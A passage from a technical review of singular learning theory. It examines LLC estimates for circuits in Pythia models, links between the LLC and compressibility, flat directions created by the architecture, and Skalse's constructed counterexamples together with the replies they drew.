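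The last row has by far the highest correlations, but it compares a small ablation, which scales a component's output down slightly, with a complete one, which sets the output to zero. The correlations show that small ablations predict the effects of complete ones, which is useful because small ablations disturb the network less. They provide little evidence about whether geometry reveals structure that ablation doesn't.

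The circuit can't be identified from curvature at the end of training either. Ji and colleagues report the traces of the circuit's 16 heads and of five randomly chosen heads outside it. The traces average 0.055 for the circuit heads and 0.048 for the others, and one of the outside heads has a higher trace than 13 of the 16 circuit heads.

### Eight heads that back each other up

Removing any one of the eight heads in layer 0 does little damage compared with removing all of them, because they partly do the same job. Over training, the sum of their Fisher traces follows the sum of the effects of removing each head separately (the correlation between changes is 0.71), but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

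Ji and colleagues expected this failure and give a small example of how it can arise. Suppose a model computes a + b − ab and both weights equal 1. The output is 1 and stays 1 if either weight is set to zero, but it drops to 0 if both are. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², which is the earlier loss with two crossing lines. The LLC is 0 for each weight on its own and 1/2 for the pair.

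This is the best illustration so far of what a singular point could reveal about a circuit. The crossing exists because either component can substitute for the other. Testing the components one at a time, whether by ablating them or measuring their geometry, would not detect it.

In the example, the LLC of the pair exceeds the sum of the separate values. The eight heads show the reverse at the scale Ji and colleagues measured, with a joint estimate of 3.90 and separate estimates that sum to 4.14. A joint value below the sum is typical of a quadratic loss such as (u + v)², where a change in one weight can offset a change in the other. The result doesn't exclude crossings, because their effect on the estimate would be small so close to the trained weights.

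Ji and colleagues also looked for interactions that the Fisher matrix can't describe. For each of 43 pairs of circuit components, they measured how much changing one component alters the network's response to changing the other. They compared this with the extra effect of ablating both components, after subtracting what a model without such interactions would predict. The median correlation over training was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, against about 0.05 for 43 control pairs.

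These correlations are weak, but they are the study's most direct evidence for the strong reading, since they concern relations between components and go beyond curvature. They don't necessarily involve singularities, however. In another of the study's examples, two components have gains a and b (the amounts by which their outputs are scaled up or down), and the loss is

log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab).

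The number κ sets the strength of the interaction. Ablating either component alone raises the loss by 0.43, whatever κ is. Ablating both raises it by 0.87 if κ = 0 and by 2.19 if κ = 2. Yet the Fisher matrix is the same in both cases, and the LLC is always 1. An interaction between two components can therefore change the higher derivatives of the loss without making the minimum more degenerate.

### Is this geometry singular?

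In this study, the term "singular" would be informative if the loss near the trained weights differed from a quadratic in ways that mattered. Ji and colleagues tested this in a region where the model's predictions barely change. Among other conditions, the divergence K had to stay below 0.02 and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

Inside that region, the loss was almost purely quadratic. With random changes of 2.5% of the typical weight size, the average loss differed from its quadratic approximation by a median of 0.04%. With changes of 10%, the difference was 0.65%.

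This test alone can't exclude degenerate directions. For the loss u⁴ + v², changes of 2.5% would give a difference of only about 0.2%, even though one of the two directions has no curvature. Ji and colleagues therefore also used a distribution that holds the steep directions close to their trained values and lets the flatter ones vary. At τr² = 10,000, the non-quadratic terms still contributed only about 0.03% of the estimate. At the scales they could test, the LLC estimate summarizes the Fisher spectrum, the list of curvatures.

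That spectrum has no gap between constrained and free directions. The count of constrained directions grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr² up to a million, and even faster over the next two tenfold increases. It would have leveled off if a component had a definite number of constrained directions and the rest were flat. By the theorem, λ is half the rank, but no measurement here gives a definite rank. Vaintrob's objection that real weight matrices have no natural cutoff seems to apply also to this model's curvatures.

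*My impression of singular learning theory*, a sceptical discussion on LessWrong, places the theory's non-trivial content in the limit where the allowed loss approaches its minimum and singular points come to dominate the volume of acceptable parameters. The Pythia-1B measurements show no sign of that limit. They don't show that higher-order geometry is unimportant everywhere.

The usual sampler gave different results because it left the region. Ji and colleagues ran the SGLD method of Lau and colleagues on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. With the settings from their own large survey, the chains moved the weights by a median of 4.8 times the weights' typical size. With the reference software's standard settings, the median was 3.0 or 6.9 times, depending on the step size. None of these chains ended inside the region.

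For the whole model at the end of training, the survey settings raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled networks had lost nearly all of the model's ability to predict closing brackets. Keeping the chains inside the region required a spring so strong that the loss no longer influenced where they went.

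With the standard settings, most of the LLC estimates also came out negative. Pythia-1B hadn't been trained specifically on bracket strings, so the sampler could find weights that did better on them.

The survey estimates followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. None of the local measures did. But changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates can't show when the ability formed. The estimates also followed the non-quadratic part of the loss, which changed in much the same way across all components. Beyond curvature, the sampler therefore mostly detects a trend in the whole model, which Ji and colleagues say doesn't mark a component's role.

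### Compressing models of up to 6.9 billion weights

Other work on the Pythia models measures the LLC of the whole network and compares it with how far the network can be compressed. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) start from a theorem about codes in which a sender transmits n examples by first describing a model and then encoding the examples with it. If the model class contains the true distribution and the examples are independent, some such code exceeds the ideal length by only the complexity terms of the free energy formula, up to a bounded remainder.

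With λ = 100 and a million examples, the leading term, λ·log n, is about 2,000 bits. The code gives short descriptions to models that occupy a large volume of parameter space, because the sender doesn't need to specify their weights precisely.

The experiments compressed models by quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels. For checkpoints of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. Straight lines fitted this relationship with R² values of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of checkpoints.

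Their argument for expecting this is informal. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume about h^d. If a cell must be no larger than the region of acceptable loss, whose volume is about ε^λ, each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits.

But a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region. The loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2, half that of u² + v². Rounding u and v separately can still change their sum by as much as the grid spacing h, so h has to be about √ε, as for u² + v². The flat direction, along which changes in u and v cancel, doesn't help quantisation because each weight is rounded separately.

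The formula also gives badly wrong absolute values. The LLC estimates for these models are in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves list as unrealistic. With these estimates, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight for a model with a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, although distinguishing even two levels takes one bit. The team compares estimates only within a single model over training, hoping that the error stays similar.

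Within a single model, however, the number of levels and the LLC both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives curves similar to plotting it against the LLC. Almost any quantity that rises steadily during training would show some correlation, so the high R² values are weaker evidence than they appear. The fits also leave out some checkpoints.

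Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, less compressible checkpoints mostly had higher LLCs, but for the largest model the relationship flattened late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected results, but adding noise of equal size to every weight gave more complicated ones, perhaps because the weights change in size. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

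The sampler may also have worked at a much coarser scale than the compression. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks' loss is about 3.3 above the trained model's, while compression was allowed to raise the loss by only 0.5. If sampling damages a network so much that its loss approaches a fixed ceiling, the estimate will rise automatically as the trained model's loss falls.

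Something similar happened in the survey by Ji and colleagues, where the whole-model estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the model's loss. The assumption that every sampled network had the same high loss explained 86% to 92% of the variation in the estimates, though much less after step 2,000. Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler and a much stronger spring, so their estimates may not have this problem. Comparing how well the LLC and the loss predict compressibility would help show whether they do.

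Even if the relationship with compressibility survives that comparison, it would support only the amount claim, and only as a measure of how precisely the weights must be set. Researchers can't tell from a single number which circuits a model with billions of weights contains, and Urdshals and colleagues don't compare that number with any known circuit. They start from the idea that a network that memorises uses more of its weights than one that has found a general rule, but the Pythia checkpoints don't provide such a pair. The modular addition networks do, so researchers could quantise memorising and generalising solutions with equal training loss and check whether the one with the higher LLC needs more bits.

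## Flat directions that come from the architecture

The studies described so far mostly treat a low or falling LLC as a sign of what a network has learned. Ruling out the architecture as the cause requires counting the flat directions that every network of that architecture has, and the extra ones that appear because a network has more units than its task requires.

### Counting the free directions

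The simplest case is rescaling. A ReLU unit with input weight b and output weight a computes a·ReLU(bx). Doubling b and halving a doesn't change the output, so if the task is to compute ReLU(x), the loss near a solution depends only on the product ab. One of the two directions is flat, and the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1. A unit with many inputs and outputs also has only one flat direction from rescaling, because all its input weights must grow by the same factor. Rescaling therefore lowers the LLC by 1/2 for every working ReLU unit.

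Two matrices that affect the output only through their product allow much more freedom. In an attention head of size k, the query and key matrices each have k columns, and the attention scores depend only on the query matrix times the transposed key matrix. One can multiply the first by any invertible k × k matrix and undo the change in the second. Such a matrix has k² entries, so there are k² flat directions. (The value and output matrices have the same freedom, and doubling one while halving the other is only one example of it.)

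Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculated how this affects the LLC. They considered a single head that has to reproduce the attention pattern of a "teacher" head, where only the query and key matrices can vary. With four-dimensional inputs and k = 2, the two matrices have 16 weights in total. If the teacher's query-key product has rank 2, four directions are flat and the LLC is (16 − 4)/2 = 6.

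Subtracting k² from the number of weights does not correct for this symmetry at lower ranks. If the teacher has rank 1, the LLC at the most natural solution, where the unused columns of both matrices are zero, is 5, with multiplicity 2. If the teacher has rank 0, both matrices are zero there and the LLC is 3.5. The symmetry creates only three flat directions at rank 1 and none at rank 0, because multiplying a zero matrix by anything leaves it zero. The LLC still falls, because the loss now rises with the fourth power of the distance in many directions. The amount of degeneracy therefore depends on what the head has learned, even though the symmetry comes from the architecture.

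Normalisation layers create flat directions in another way, by restricting the inputs to the next layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and rescales the result, so its outputs always sum to zero. Adding the same amount to all of one unit's weights in the next layer therefore doesn't change that unit's output. This gives one flat direction per unit, which exists before training starts. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) proves that a LayerNorm before a single linear layer with m outputs lowers that layer's LLC by m/2.

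RMSNorm, a common alternative, rescales the numbers without subtracting their mean. Its outputs lie on a sphere, which isn't contained in any plane, so it doesn't change the LLC of the next matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 outputs, switching between the two kinds of normalisation would change the LLC by 500. Chun proved this only for a single layer with squared loss, but conjectures that it also holds for individual layers of deep networks.

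The estimator detected the effect in small experiments. For a layer with five inputs and four outputs, Chun estimated an LLC of 12.0 with unrestricted inputs and 9.9 with inputs confined to a plane through the origin. This drop of 2.1 is close to the predicted 2. However, the exact values for the layer as Chun describes it are 10 and 8. Adding four bias weights would raise them to 12 and 10, so the experiment may have included biases.

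Chun also put a bump in the plane. In theory, any bump restores the full LLC. But a narrow bump of height 2 raised the estimate only from 9.94 to 10.27, while a wide one of the same height raised it to 11.71. Few data points lay on the narrow bump, so the sampler could barely detect it.

A ReLU unit is dead when its input is clearly negative for every example. Dead units produce the largest number of flat directions for their size, because small changes to any of their parameters leave the loss unchanged. A unit with three inputs, a bias and two outputs has six flat directions when it is dead and one when it is working.

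The table shows how much each source lowers the LLC below half the number of weights, assuming the example has no other degeneracy. The last row covers a hidden unit that the task doesn't need.

| Source | Example | Weights | Flat directions | LLC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | A working ReLU unit with one input and one output | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Invertible changes | Query and key matrices of rank 2, with four-dimensional inputs | 16 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
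| LayerNorm | The next matrix, with five inputs and four outputs | 20 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Dead unit | A ReLU unit with three inputs, a bias and two outputs | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Spare unit | A tanh unit with both weights at zero | 2 | 2, but not both at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Not every symmetry creates a flat direction. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged but moves the parameters to a separate point instead of along a continuous path. Varadarajan and colleagues note that, for this reason, finite symmetry groups leave the LLC unchanged.

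### One spare unit makes a singularity

The last row of the table describes a singularity in the strict geometric sense. Suppose the correct output is always zero and the network is a single unit, a·tanh(bx). It fits perfectly if a = 0 or b = 0, and these two lines cross at the origin. Since tanh(bx) is close to bx when b is small, the loss near the crossing is almost proportional to a²b². The LLC is therefore 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, as for the crossing lines in the first table of this reference. The theorem in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives the same two values.

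This network has learned no features and no algorithm beyond outputting zero, yet its best parameters form a set with a singular point. Murfet told Filan that "symmetry" isn't enough to describe cases where one can move in either of two directions but not both. As with the model u·v·x, the singular point would disappear if the task needed the unit, so it shows only that the network has more units than the task requires.

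With more spare units, the effect becomes very large. For a network with one input and one output, the theorem's counting rule gives an upper bound on the LLC at the point where all the spare weights are zero. The rule adds up the exponents in the activation function's Taylor series, smallest first, until the sum reaches the number of spare units. The bound is half the number of exponents added, and if only part of the last exponent fits, it counts as that fraction. For tanh, the exponents are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first ten add up to 100, so the bound for a hundred spare units is 5, which is also the exact value in this case.

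A hundred spare units have 100 input weights and 100 output weights. If the output weights are zero and the input weights are nonzero and all different in size, the loss rises quadratically in the output weights and is flat in the input weights, so the LLC is 50. Both solutions output zero for every input. The LLC can therefore differ by a factor of ten between solutions with the same architecture, even when the function and every computation that contributes to it are the same. Like the duplicated tanh units, this is a difficulty for the amount claim.

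The rule also applies when some of the units are needed. With one needed tanh unit and one spare, it gives a bound of 3/2 if both of the spare unit's weights are zero, and 5/4 if its output weight is zero and its input weight matches the needed unit's. The 5/4 bound equals the LLC of the duplicated solution in the two-unit network discussed earlier. With two or more inputs, the rule can overestimate the LLC. For a linear network with two 100 × 100 matrices and a target of zero, it gives 5,000, while the actual LLC is 3,750.

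### Symmetries that influence training

The architecture determines which flat directions exist, and it can also influence where training goes. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, studied losses with a mirror symmetry, meaning that reflecting the parameter vector in some plane, the mirror, leaves the loss unchanged. A parameter vector and its reflection have the same loss, but the point halfway between them lies on the mirror and has smaller weights. Strong enough weight decay therefore makes every minimum lie on the mirror. Once training reaches the mirror, it stays there, because the gradient there has no component pointing off the mirror.

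A small example shows how this produces zeros. Suppose a weight v should equal 0.1, and training minimises (v − 0.1)² + 0.2v². The best value is about 0.083, so weight decay shrinks the weight but doesn't make it zero. If we instead write v as a product uw and use the penalty 0.2(u² + w²), the smallest penalty for a given product is 0.4|uw|, and the best product is exactly zero. Both versions can represent the same functions, but only the product version, which has the rescaling symmetry, gives a sparse solution.

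Strong gradient noise can have a similar effect without weight decay. In Ziyin's experiments, ordinary linear regression did not become sparse at any learning rate, but it did at high learning rates when each weight was replaced by a product of two weights. Noisy training also favoured low-rank solutions when two matrices were multiplied, but not after Ziyin broke the symmetry with a residual connection. In the image classifier ResNet18, weight decay led many neurons in the penultimate layer to form groups that responded almost alike, as expected from the symmetry under swapping units. Such groups were rare without weight decay.

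Ziyin emphasises that reflections cause these effects, and that continuous symmetries matter only because they often include reflections. So a finite symmetry, such as swapping two units, can affect training even though it adds no flat direction.

This makes it hard to separate architectural from learned degeneracy. In the earlier example, the product goes to zero because the correct value, 0.1, is small compared with the weight decay. If the correct value were 1, the product would settle at 0.8. The symmetry creates the pressure towards zero, and the data determine which weights stay nonzero. A low-rank query-key product could therefore reflect a simple pattern in the data, strong weight decay, or both.

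It also means that the LLC can fall with no change in what a network does. The hundred spare tanh units with output weights of zero are an example. Their input weights have no effect on the data loss, so weight decay gradually shrinks them to zero, while the network's output stays at zero throughout. The exact LLC remains 50 until the input weights reach zero, but an estimate at any fixed scale should fall from about 50 towards 5 as they shrink. The shrinking normalisation weights in the regression transformer may have a related cause, because each one multiplies weights in the next layer and so has a rescaling symmetry with them.

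### Degeneracy as an obstacle

Bushnaq and colleagues, by contrast, treat degeneracy mainly as a nuisance, because weights that play no part in the computation make it harder to see the ones that do. They describe three structures inside a network that create flat directions on its training data.

- **Dependent activations.** Suppose two units always have the same output and feed a layer of four units. Raising the four weights from one unit and lowering the four from the other by the same amounts changes nothing. This gives four flat directions, which lower the LLC by 2.
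- **Dependent gradients.** Suppose the network's output depends only on the sum of the inputs to two units, which both read from a layer of five. Opposite changes to their incoming weights cancel, giving five flat directions. In general, such changes are only guaranteed to cancel to first order, so the loss may still rise slowly.
- **Synchronised units.** If several ReLU units are active on exactly the same examples, they act together as a linear layer, and small invertible changes can mix their incoming weights as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing. A group of three has up to nine flat directions, of which three are ordinary rescalings.

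Rescaling is the case of a synchronised group with only one unit, so the same formula covers both rescaling and the learned symmetry. Attention heads can also be synchronised. If two heads of size 64 always have the same attention pattern, this creates up to 8,192 flat directions in addition to those that every head has.

Real networks rarely contain exact dependencies, so Bushnaq and colleagues count a direction as free if moving along it raises the loss by less than a chosen tolerance. They propose rewriting the network so that changes along the free directions no longer affect its description. They show that a ReLU network with exactly dependent activations or exactly synchronised units can be rewritten so that fewer pairs of variables in neighbouring layers interact. This rewriting removes at least one interaction for each flat direction beyond the ordinary rescalings. Their more practical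 method, the Interaction Basis, chooses new coordinates for every layer and drops those that never vary or never affect the output. It handles dependent activations and gradients, but not synchronised units.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that networks made of separate modules should tend to have lower LLCs. If the modules don't interact, a free direction in one stays free whatever happens in the others. A connection between modules removes some of this freedom, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of its strength. With a loss tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 removes half as much freedom as one of strength 1, and a connection of strength 0.01 removes none. If this is right, one could look for circuits by dividing a network where the connections remove the least freedom. But the argument is heuristic, and they acknowledge that it ignores flat directions involving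 the connections themselves, so real networks might not follow it.

They only conjectured that their new coordinates would make real networks easier to interpret, and left testing this to a companion paper. A year later, four of the eight authors had turned to a different method, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). It splits a network's weights into a sum of components, each a full list of weights that may span several layers. The components are trained to meet three conditions: they should add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible, which in practice means low-rank.

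Flat directions still matter here, but which directions are flat depends on the input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Changing the weights along the component that stores this fact changes the output on inputs where the network uses it, but removing the component has no effect on other inputs. A mechanism is therefore a direction in which changing the weights affects the output on only a few inputs. Averaging the loss over all the data hides this difference between inputs.

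The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, with small errors. In the toy model of superposition, it found one component for each feature, whereas the LLC doesn't show how many features a network represents. The method doesn't use the LLC, so its success at finding structure in the weights isn't a success for the LLC. It also doesn't achieve the original aim of a description that is the same for every parametrisation, because its components must add up to one particular setting of the weights. Braun and colleagues say the method must use less computation and be less sensitive to training settings before it can work on larger models.

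### Do the boring directions cancel?

Murfet calls architectural symmetries such as rescaling boring, and trusts changes in LLC estimates more than their absolute values. Comparing checkpoints may therefore answer the worry about architecture. If every checkpoint of a network has the same 1,000 architectural flat directions, they lower each checkpoint's LLC by 500 and don't affect the differences between checkpoints.

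The reply works well for some of these sources. A ReLU unit has one rescaling direction as long as it remains active, and LayerNorm restricts its outputs in the same way throughout training. Because these directions stay constant, they can't explain why the LLC rises or falls during training, although they do affect comparisons between architectures.

However, subtracting two LLC estimates may not remove their shared part as completely as subtracting the exact values would. Chun's theorem predicts that LayerNorm lowers the LLC of a layer with ten outputs by exactly 5. For one such layer, with only 120 weights, the median estimated drop was 3.68, and the estimates from different random seeds formed two clusters, one near 3 and one between 7 and 8.

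Dead units are a harder test because their number changes during training. A ReLU unit with ten inputs, a bias and one output has 12 parameters. It adds up to 5.5 to the LLC while it is active and nothing once it is dead. If 20 such units die between two checkpoints, the LLC could fall by 110. That drop may mean that the network has found a simpler solution, or only that it has lost units.

Suppose instead that the output weights of the 20 units were already zero. Each unit then adds only 1/2 to the LLC, because its incoming weights can change without affecting the function. If the biases later drift so low that the units never activate, the LLC falls by another 10, although the function never changes. The flat directions don't cancel when the two checkpoints are compared, because each checkpoint has a different number of them, and this difference has nothing to do with the algorithm.

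Some units die because of the data and the course of training, so their deaths are part of the network's development, as with the pentagon's dead feature in the toy model of superposition. A proponent could cite these cases, but they support only the deflationary reading, that the LLC reflects how many weights are in use. Finding out whether a unit's death changed the computation still requires examining the unit.

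Researchers can easily find dead units by running the training data through each checkpoint and listing the units that never activate. They can then estimate the LLC again while varying only the weights of the units that are active at both checkpoints. If the LLC still dips, the dead units' own weights can't be the cause.

This objection doesn't apply to the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, because it has no ReLU units. But its query-key products can lose rank, and the formula of Varadarajan and colleagues shows how much that could change the LLC. For a head of size 64 with 512-dimensional inputs, the LLC is 30,720 at full rank and 23,424 at half rank. Subtracting k² would give 30,720 in both cases. The singular values of each head's query-key product take little compute to calculate at every checkpoint, and they would show whether a fall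 in the LLC coincides with a loss of rank.

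## Constructed models in which the flattest solution is not the simplest

Spare and dead units can lower a network's LLC without changing what it computes. A designer can also construct a model whose more complicated solutions have lower LLCs than its simpler ones. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, uses this possibility to argue that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise.

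He expects a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to predict new points badly. Yet a neural network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, predicts well. (A commenter objected that polynomial regression also often improves with more terms.) Such a network can often fit randomly labelled images too, so it must favour some of the functions that fit its data over others. This preference is called its inductive bias.

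Some introductions to singular learning theory suggest that learning favours simple functions because it favours parameters with a low learning coefficient. These parameters use few effective weights, and functions that need few weights are said to be simple. Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems and thinks Bayesian learning is a fair approximation to gradient descent, but he rejects the step from few effective weights to simple functions. He argues that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and parametrisation, and the theorems hold for a huge variety of both, so they can't imply that the favoured functions are simple.

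### Five polynomials through one point

Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only data point is f(1) = 1, which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant function 1 the simplest. He argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions around it leave the function unchanged.

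This isn't quite right, because with one data point the loss rises quadratically in θ₁ at every solution, so λ is 1/2 for all five. With enough data to determine the polynomial, the loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each term. A product of separate weights adds 1/2 to λ whether its target is 0 or 1, and however many factors it has, so λ is always 5/2 and only the multiplicity m differs.

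Skalse's ranking does hold for λ if the factors within each product are all the same weight, which makes the model θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵. A k-th power that should be zero then adds only 1/(2k) to λ.

| Correct function | λ, separate weights | m, separate weights | λ, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1.54 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.52 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 1.39 |
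| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 1.14 |

As Skalse says, even the original model can favour x⁴ when data are scarce, but this is because of the typical size of the coefficients, not λ. If each weight is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x⁴ has a standard deviation of 0.58. The constant term has a standard deviation of only 0.064, because it is the product of five weights and such a product is usually tiny. When the model is fitted to f(1) = 1, most of that value will therefore come from the x⁴ term.

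### A lookup table with a lower coefficient than the rule

A smaller model with two branches, each with prior probability 1/2, makes it easier to compare two solutions on the same data. One branch outputs (1 − v) times a simple rule that is correct for every input. The other outputs (1 − u) times a lookup table that is correct on the training inputs and zero elsewhere. The priors on u and v are uniform between 0 and 1. If the correct outputs have a mean square of 1 on the training inputs, the two losses are v² and u². Both solutions have λ = 1/2, and the posterior always gives the two branches equal weight.

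We now replace u by s², where s has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Every u comes from exactly one s, so the branch computes the same functions as before. But its loss is now s⁴, which is below ε when s is below ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Ignoring constants, the free energy formula gives odds of n^(1/2 − 1/4) = n^(1/4) in favour of the table, or 10 to 1 at n = 10,000.

The posterior weights can also be calculated exactly. Integrating exp(−n·v²) gives about 0.0089 for the rule, and integrating exp(−n·s⁴) gives about 0.0906 for the table. The odds are 10.2 to 1 in favor of the table, so it has 91% of the posterior, although it outputs zero for every new input.

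The effect is weaker if u is a product of two separate weights, s·t, as in Skalse's polynomial. λ stays at 1/2 and m rises to 2. The table is still favoured, by 5.6 to 1 at n = 10,000 and by about 10 to 1 at n = 100 million, where s² gives 102 to 1. A designer can favour the rule just as easily by writing v as the fourth power of a weight. This lowers the rule's coefficient to 1/8, and the rule is then favoured over the s² version of the table by about 3 to 1 at n = 10,000.

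The two solutions have equal training loss, but the one that stores more information has the lower LLC, so the amount claim is false as a general statement.

### Why this doesn't contradict invariance

Lau and colleagues proved that λ is unchanged by a smooth change of variables whose inverse is also smooth. The change u = s² is smooth, but its inverse, √u, has infinite slope at u = 0, where the solution lies. Values of u below 0.0001, which make up 0.01% of the range of u, correspond to values of s below 0.01, which make up 1% of the range of s. A change such as u = (s + s²)/2, whose slope stays between 1/2 and 3/2, would have left λ at 1/2.

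The substitution also changes the prior. A uniform prior on s is the same as a prior on u with density 1/(2√u), which is infinite at u = 0. Under the original prior, the density of s would be 2s and the posterior would not have changed. One reply in *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* points out that the coefficient doesn't depend on the prior under very weak conditions, one of which is that the prior doesn't vanish. The density 2s does vanish at the solution. So the invariance theorem guarantees that the LLC stays the same under a harmless relabelling of the weights, but not when a designer makes more of the parameter space correspond to functions near a chosen one.

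### Crossings that attract no extra volume

Skalse also doubts that crossings of low-loss valleys dominate the posterior in real networks. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same two lines as x²y². If x and y run from −1 to 1, the central square covering 1% of the area contains 10% of the region where min(|x|, |y|) is below 0.001, which matches its share of the length of the two lines. The same square contains 42% of the region where x²y² is below 0.000001, and this share approaches 100% as the threshold approaches zero.

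The difference arises because x²y² is very flat around the crossing and min(|x|, |y|) isn't, so a crossing alone isn't enough to attract the posterior. Watanabe's theorem covers only analytic losses such as x²y², and networks with ReLU units generally don't have analytic losses. But ReLU networks don't necessarily behave like min(|x|, |y|), since their losses also contain products of weights. Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a separate objection about finite data.

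### Replies from the theory's proponents

Murfet replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* and conceded a good deal. He wasn't sure which solution in an early version of the polynomial example had the lower coefficient, but he agreed that one could build a model with the ordering Skalse wanted. Skalse's notion of simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The LLC, Murfet answered, instead measures the information needed to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model.

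Murfet separated the question of how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining the general possibility, provided that the Bayesian and large-sample approximations are good enough. It offers no deep reason for the success of neural networks. What it does offer is a formula for the expected error,

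L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another constant of the model and data. The question then becomes why all three numbers are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepts that this is a real advance but expects to learn more by studying the parametrisation directly.

Murfet also said he had met people who believed the theory had already solved the problem, and he called Skalse's complaint about introductory posts fair. He thinks the theory is useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse also expects it to help there. Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expects λ to correlate reasonably well with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse also believes in this correlation, at least for neural networks, but says it doesn't follow from the theorems.

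Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ is defined for a particular data distribution, prior and parametrisation, so the theory doesn't ignore the parametrisation. He is right about the definition, and the polynomial and lookup-table examples work only because λ depends on how a function is parametrised. But Skalse's argument requires only the weaker claim that the theorems apply equally to good and bad parametrisations.

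Another commenter asked why a disagreement between λ and Kolmogorov complexity counts against the theory, since if networks learned the functions with low λ, the theory would be the better account of them. That would be a good answer to the claim that the theory makes false predictions, but Skalse claims that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise. A model that meets all the theory's assumptions and generalises badly is enough to show that.

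### Why neural networks might be different

Two replies give reasons why low LLCs and simple functions might go together in neural networks. One, in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, considers a network with four hidden units that learns from data generated by a network with three. The spare unit creates extra freedom, so the learner's best solutions have a lower LLC than they would if the data required all four units.

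The hundred spare tanh units of the previous section have an LLC as low as 5, but if the correct function needed all of them, the LLC would be 100. With large samples, a Bayesian learner's expected error is about λ/n, where λ is the LLC and n is the number of samples, so a function that needs every unit takes twenty times as much data to learn to the same accuracy. Skalse replied that this amounts to assuming that the network's inductive bias matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. That is still an assumption about the world, but it is more specific than assuming that networks favour simplicity, and it gives a reason that depends on the architecture.

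The other reply concerns ReLU networks with one input, whose outputs are straight segments joined at kinks. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears from the function, and its hidden position can then move without changing the function until it meets the next kink. Simpler functions therefore allow more of these movements. The polynomial model does not have exactly the same symmetries everywhere, as the commenter claimed in contrasting the two, because θ₂θ₃ = c is a hyperbola for any nonzero c and a pair of crossing lines for c = 0.

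The commenter conjectured that λ ranks functions in much the same way across model classes and that many details of the architecture don't matter, just as many microscopic details don't matter near a physical phase transition. The lookup-table example rules out a similar ranking across arbitrary classes. Skalse doubts there is one even across ordinary classes, because convolutional and fully connected networks generalise noticeably differently. His examples can't settle whether a weaker version of the conjecture holds within the architectures people use.

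### Counting the parameters that give each function

Skalse prefers an explanation that needs no singularities. He makes two empirical claims about neural networks. The first is that simple functions have exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones. The second is that gradient descent behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings near the origin that fit the data. Together they imply that training will probably find a simple function. He argues that λ is unnecessary if one has to assume anyway that low λ means simplicity.

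A commenter pointed out a gap in this explanation too. One can describe a function by describing the parametrisation and then the region of parameter space that gives the function. If a fraction P of the settings gives it, locating the region takes about log₂(1/P) bits. The function's Kolmogorov complexity K can't exceed the total, so

P ≤ 2^(−K + ℓ + constant),

where ℓ is the length of the description of the parametrisation. If ℓ is small, complex functions can't have many settings. But this is only an upper limit, so simple functions may have few settings as well. Polynomial models can satisfy it and still generalise badly. Neither λ nor this limit explains why neural networks give so many simple functions a large share of the settings.

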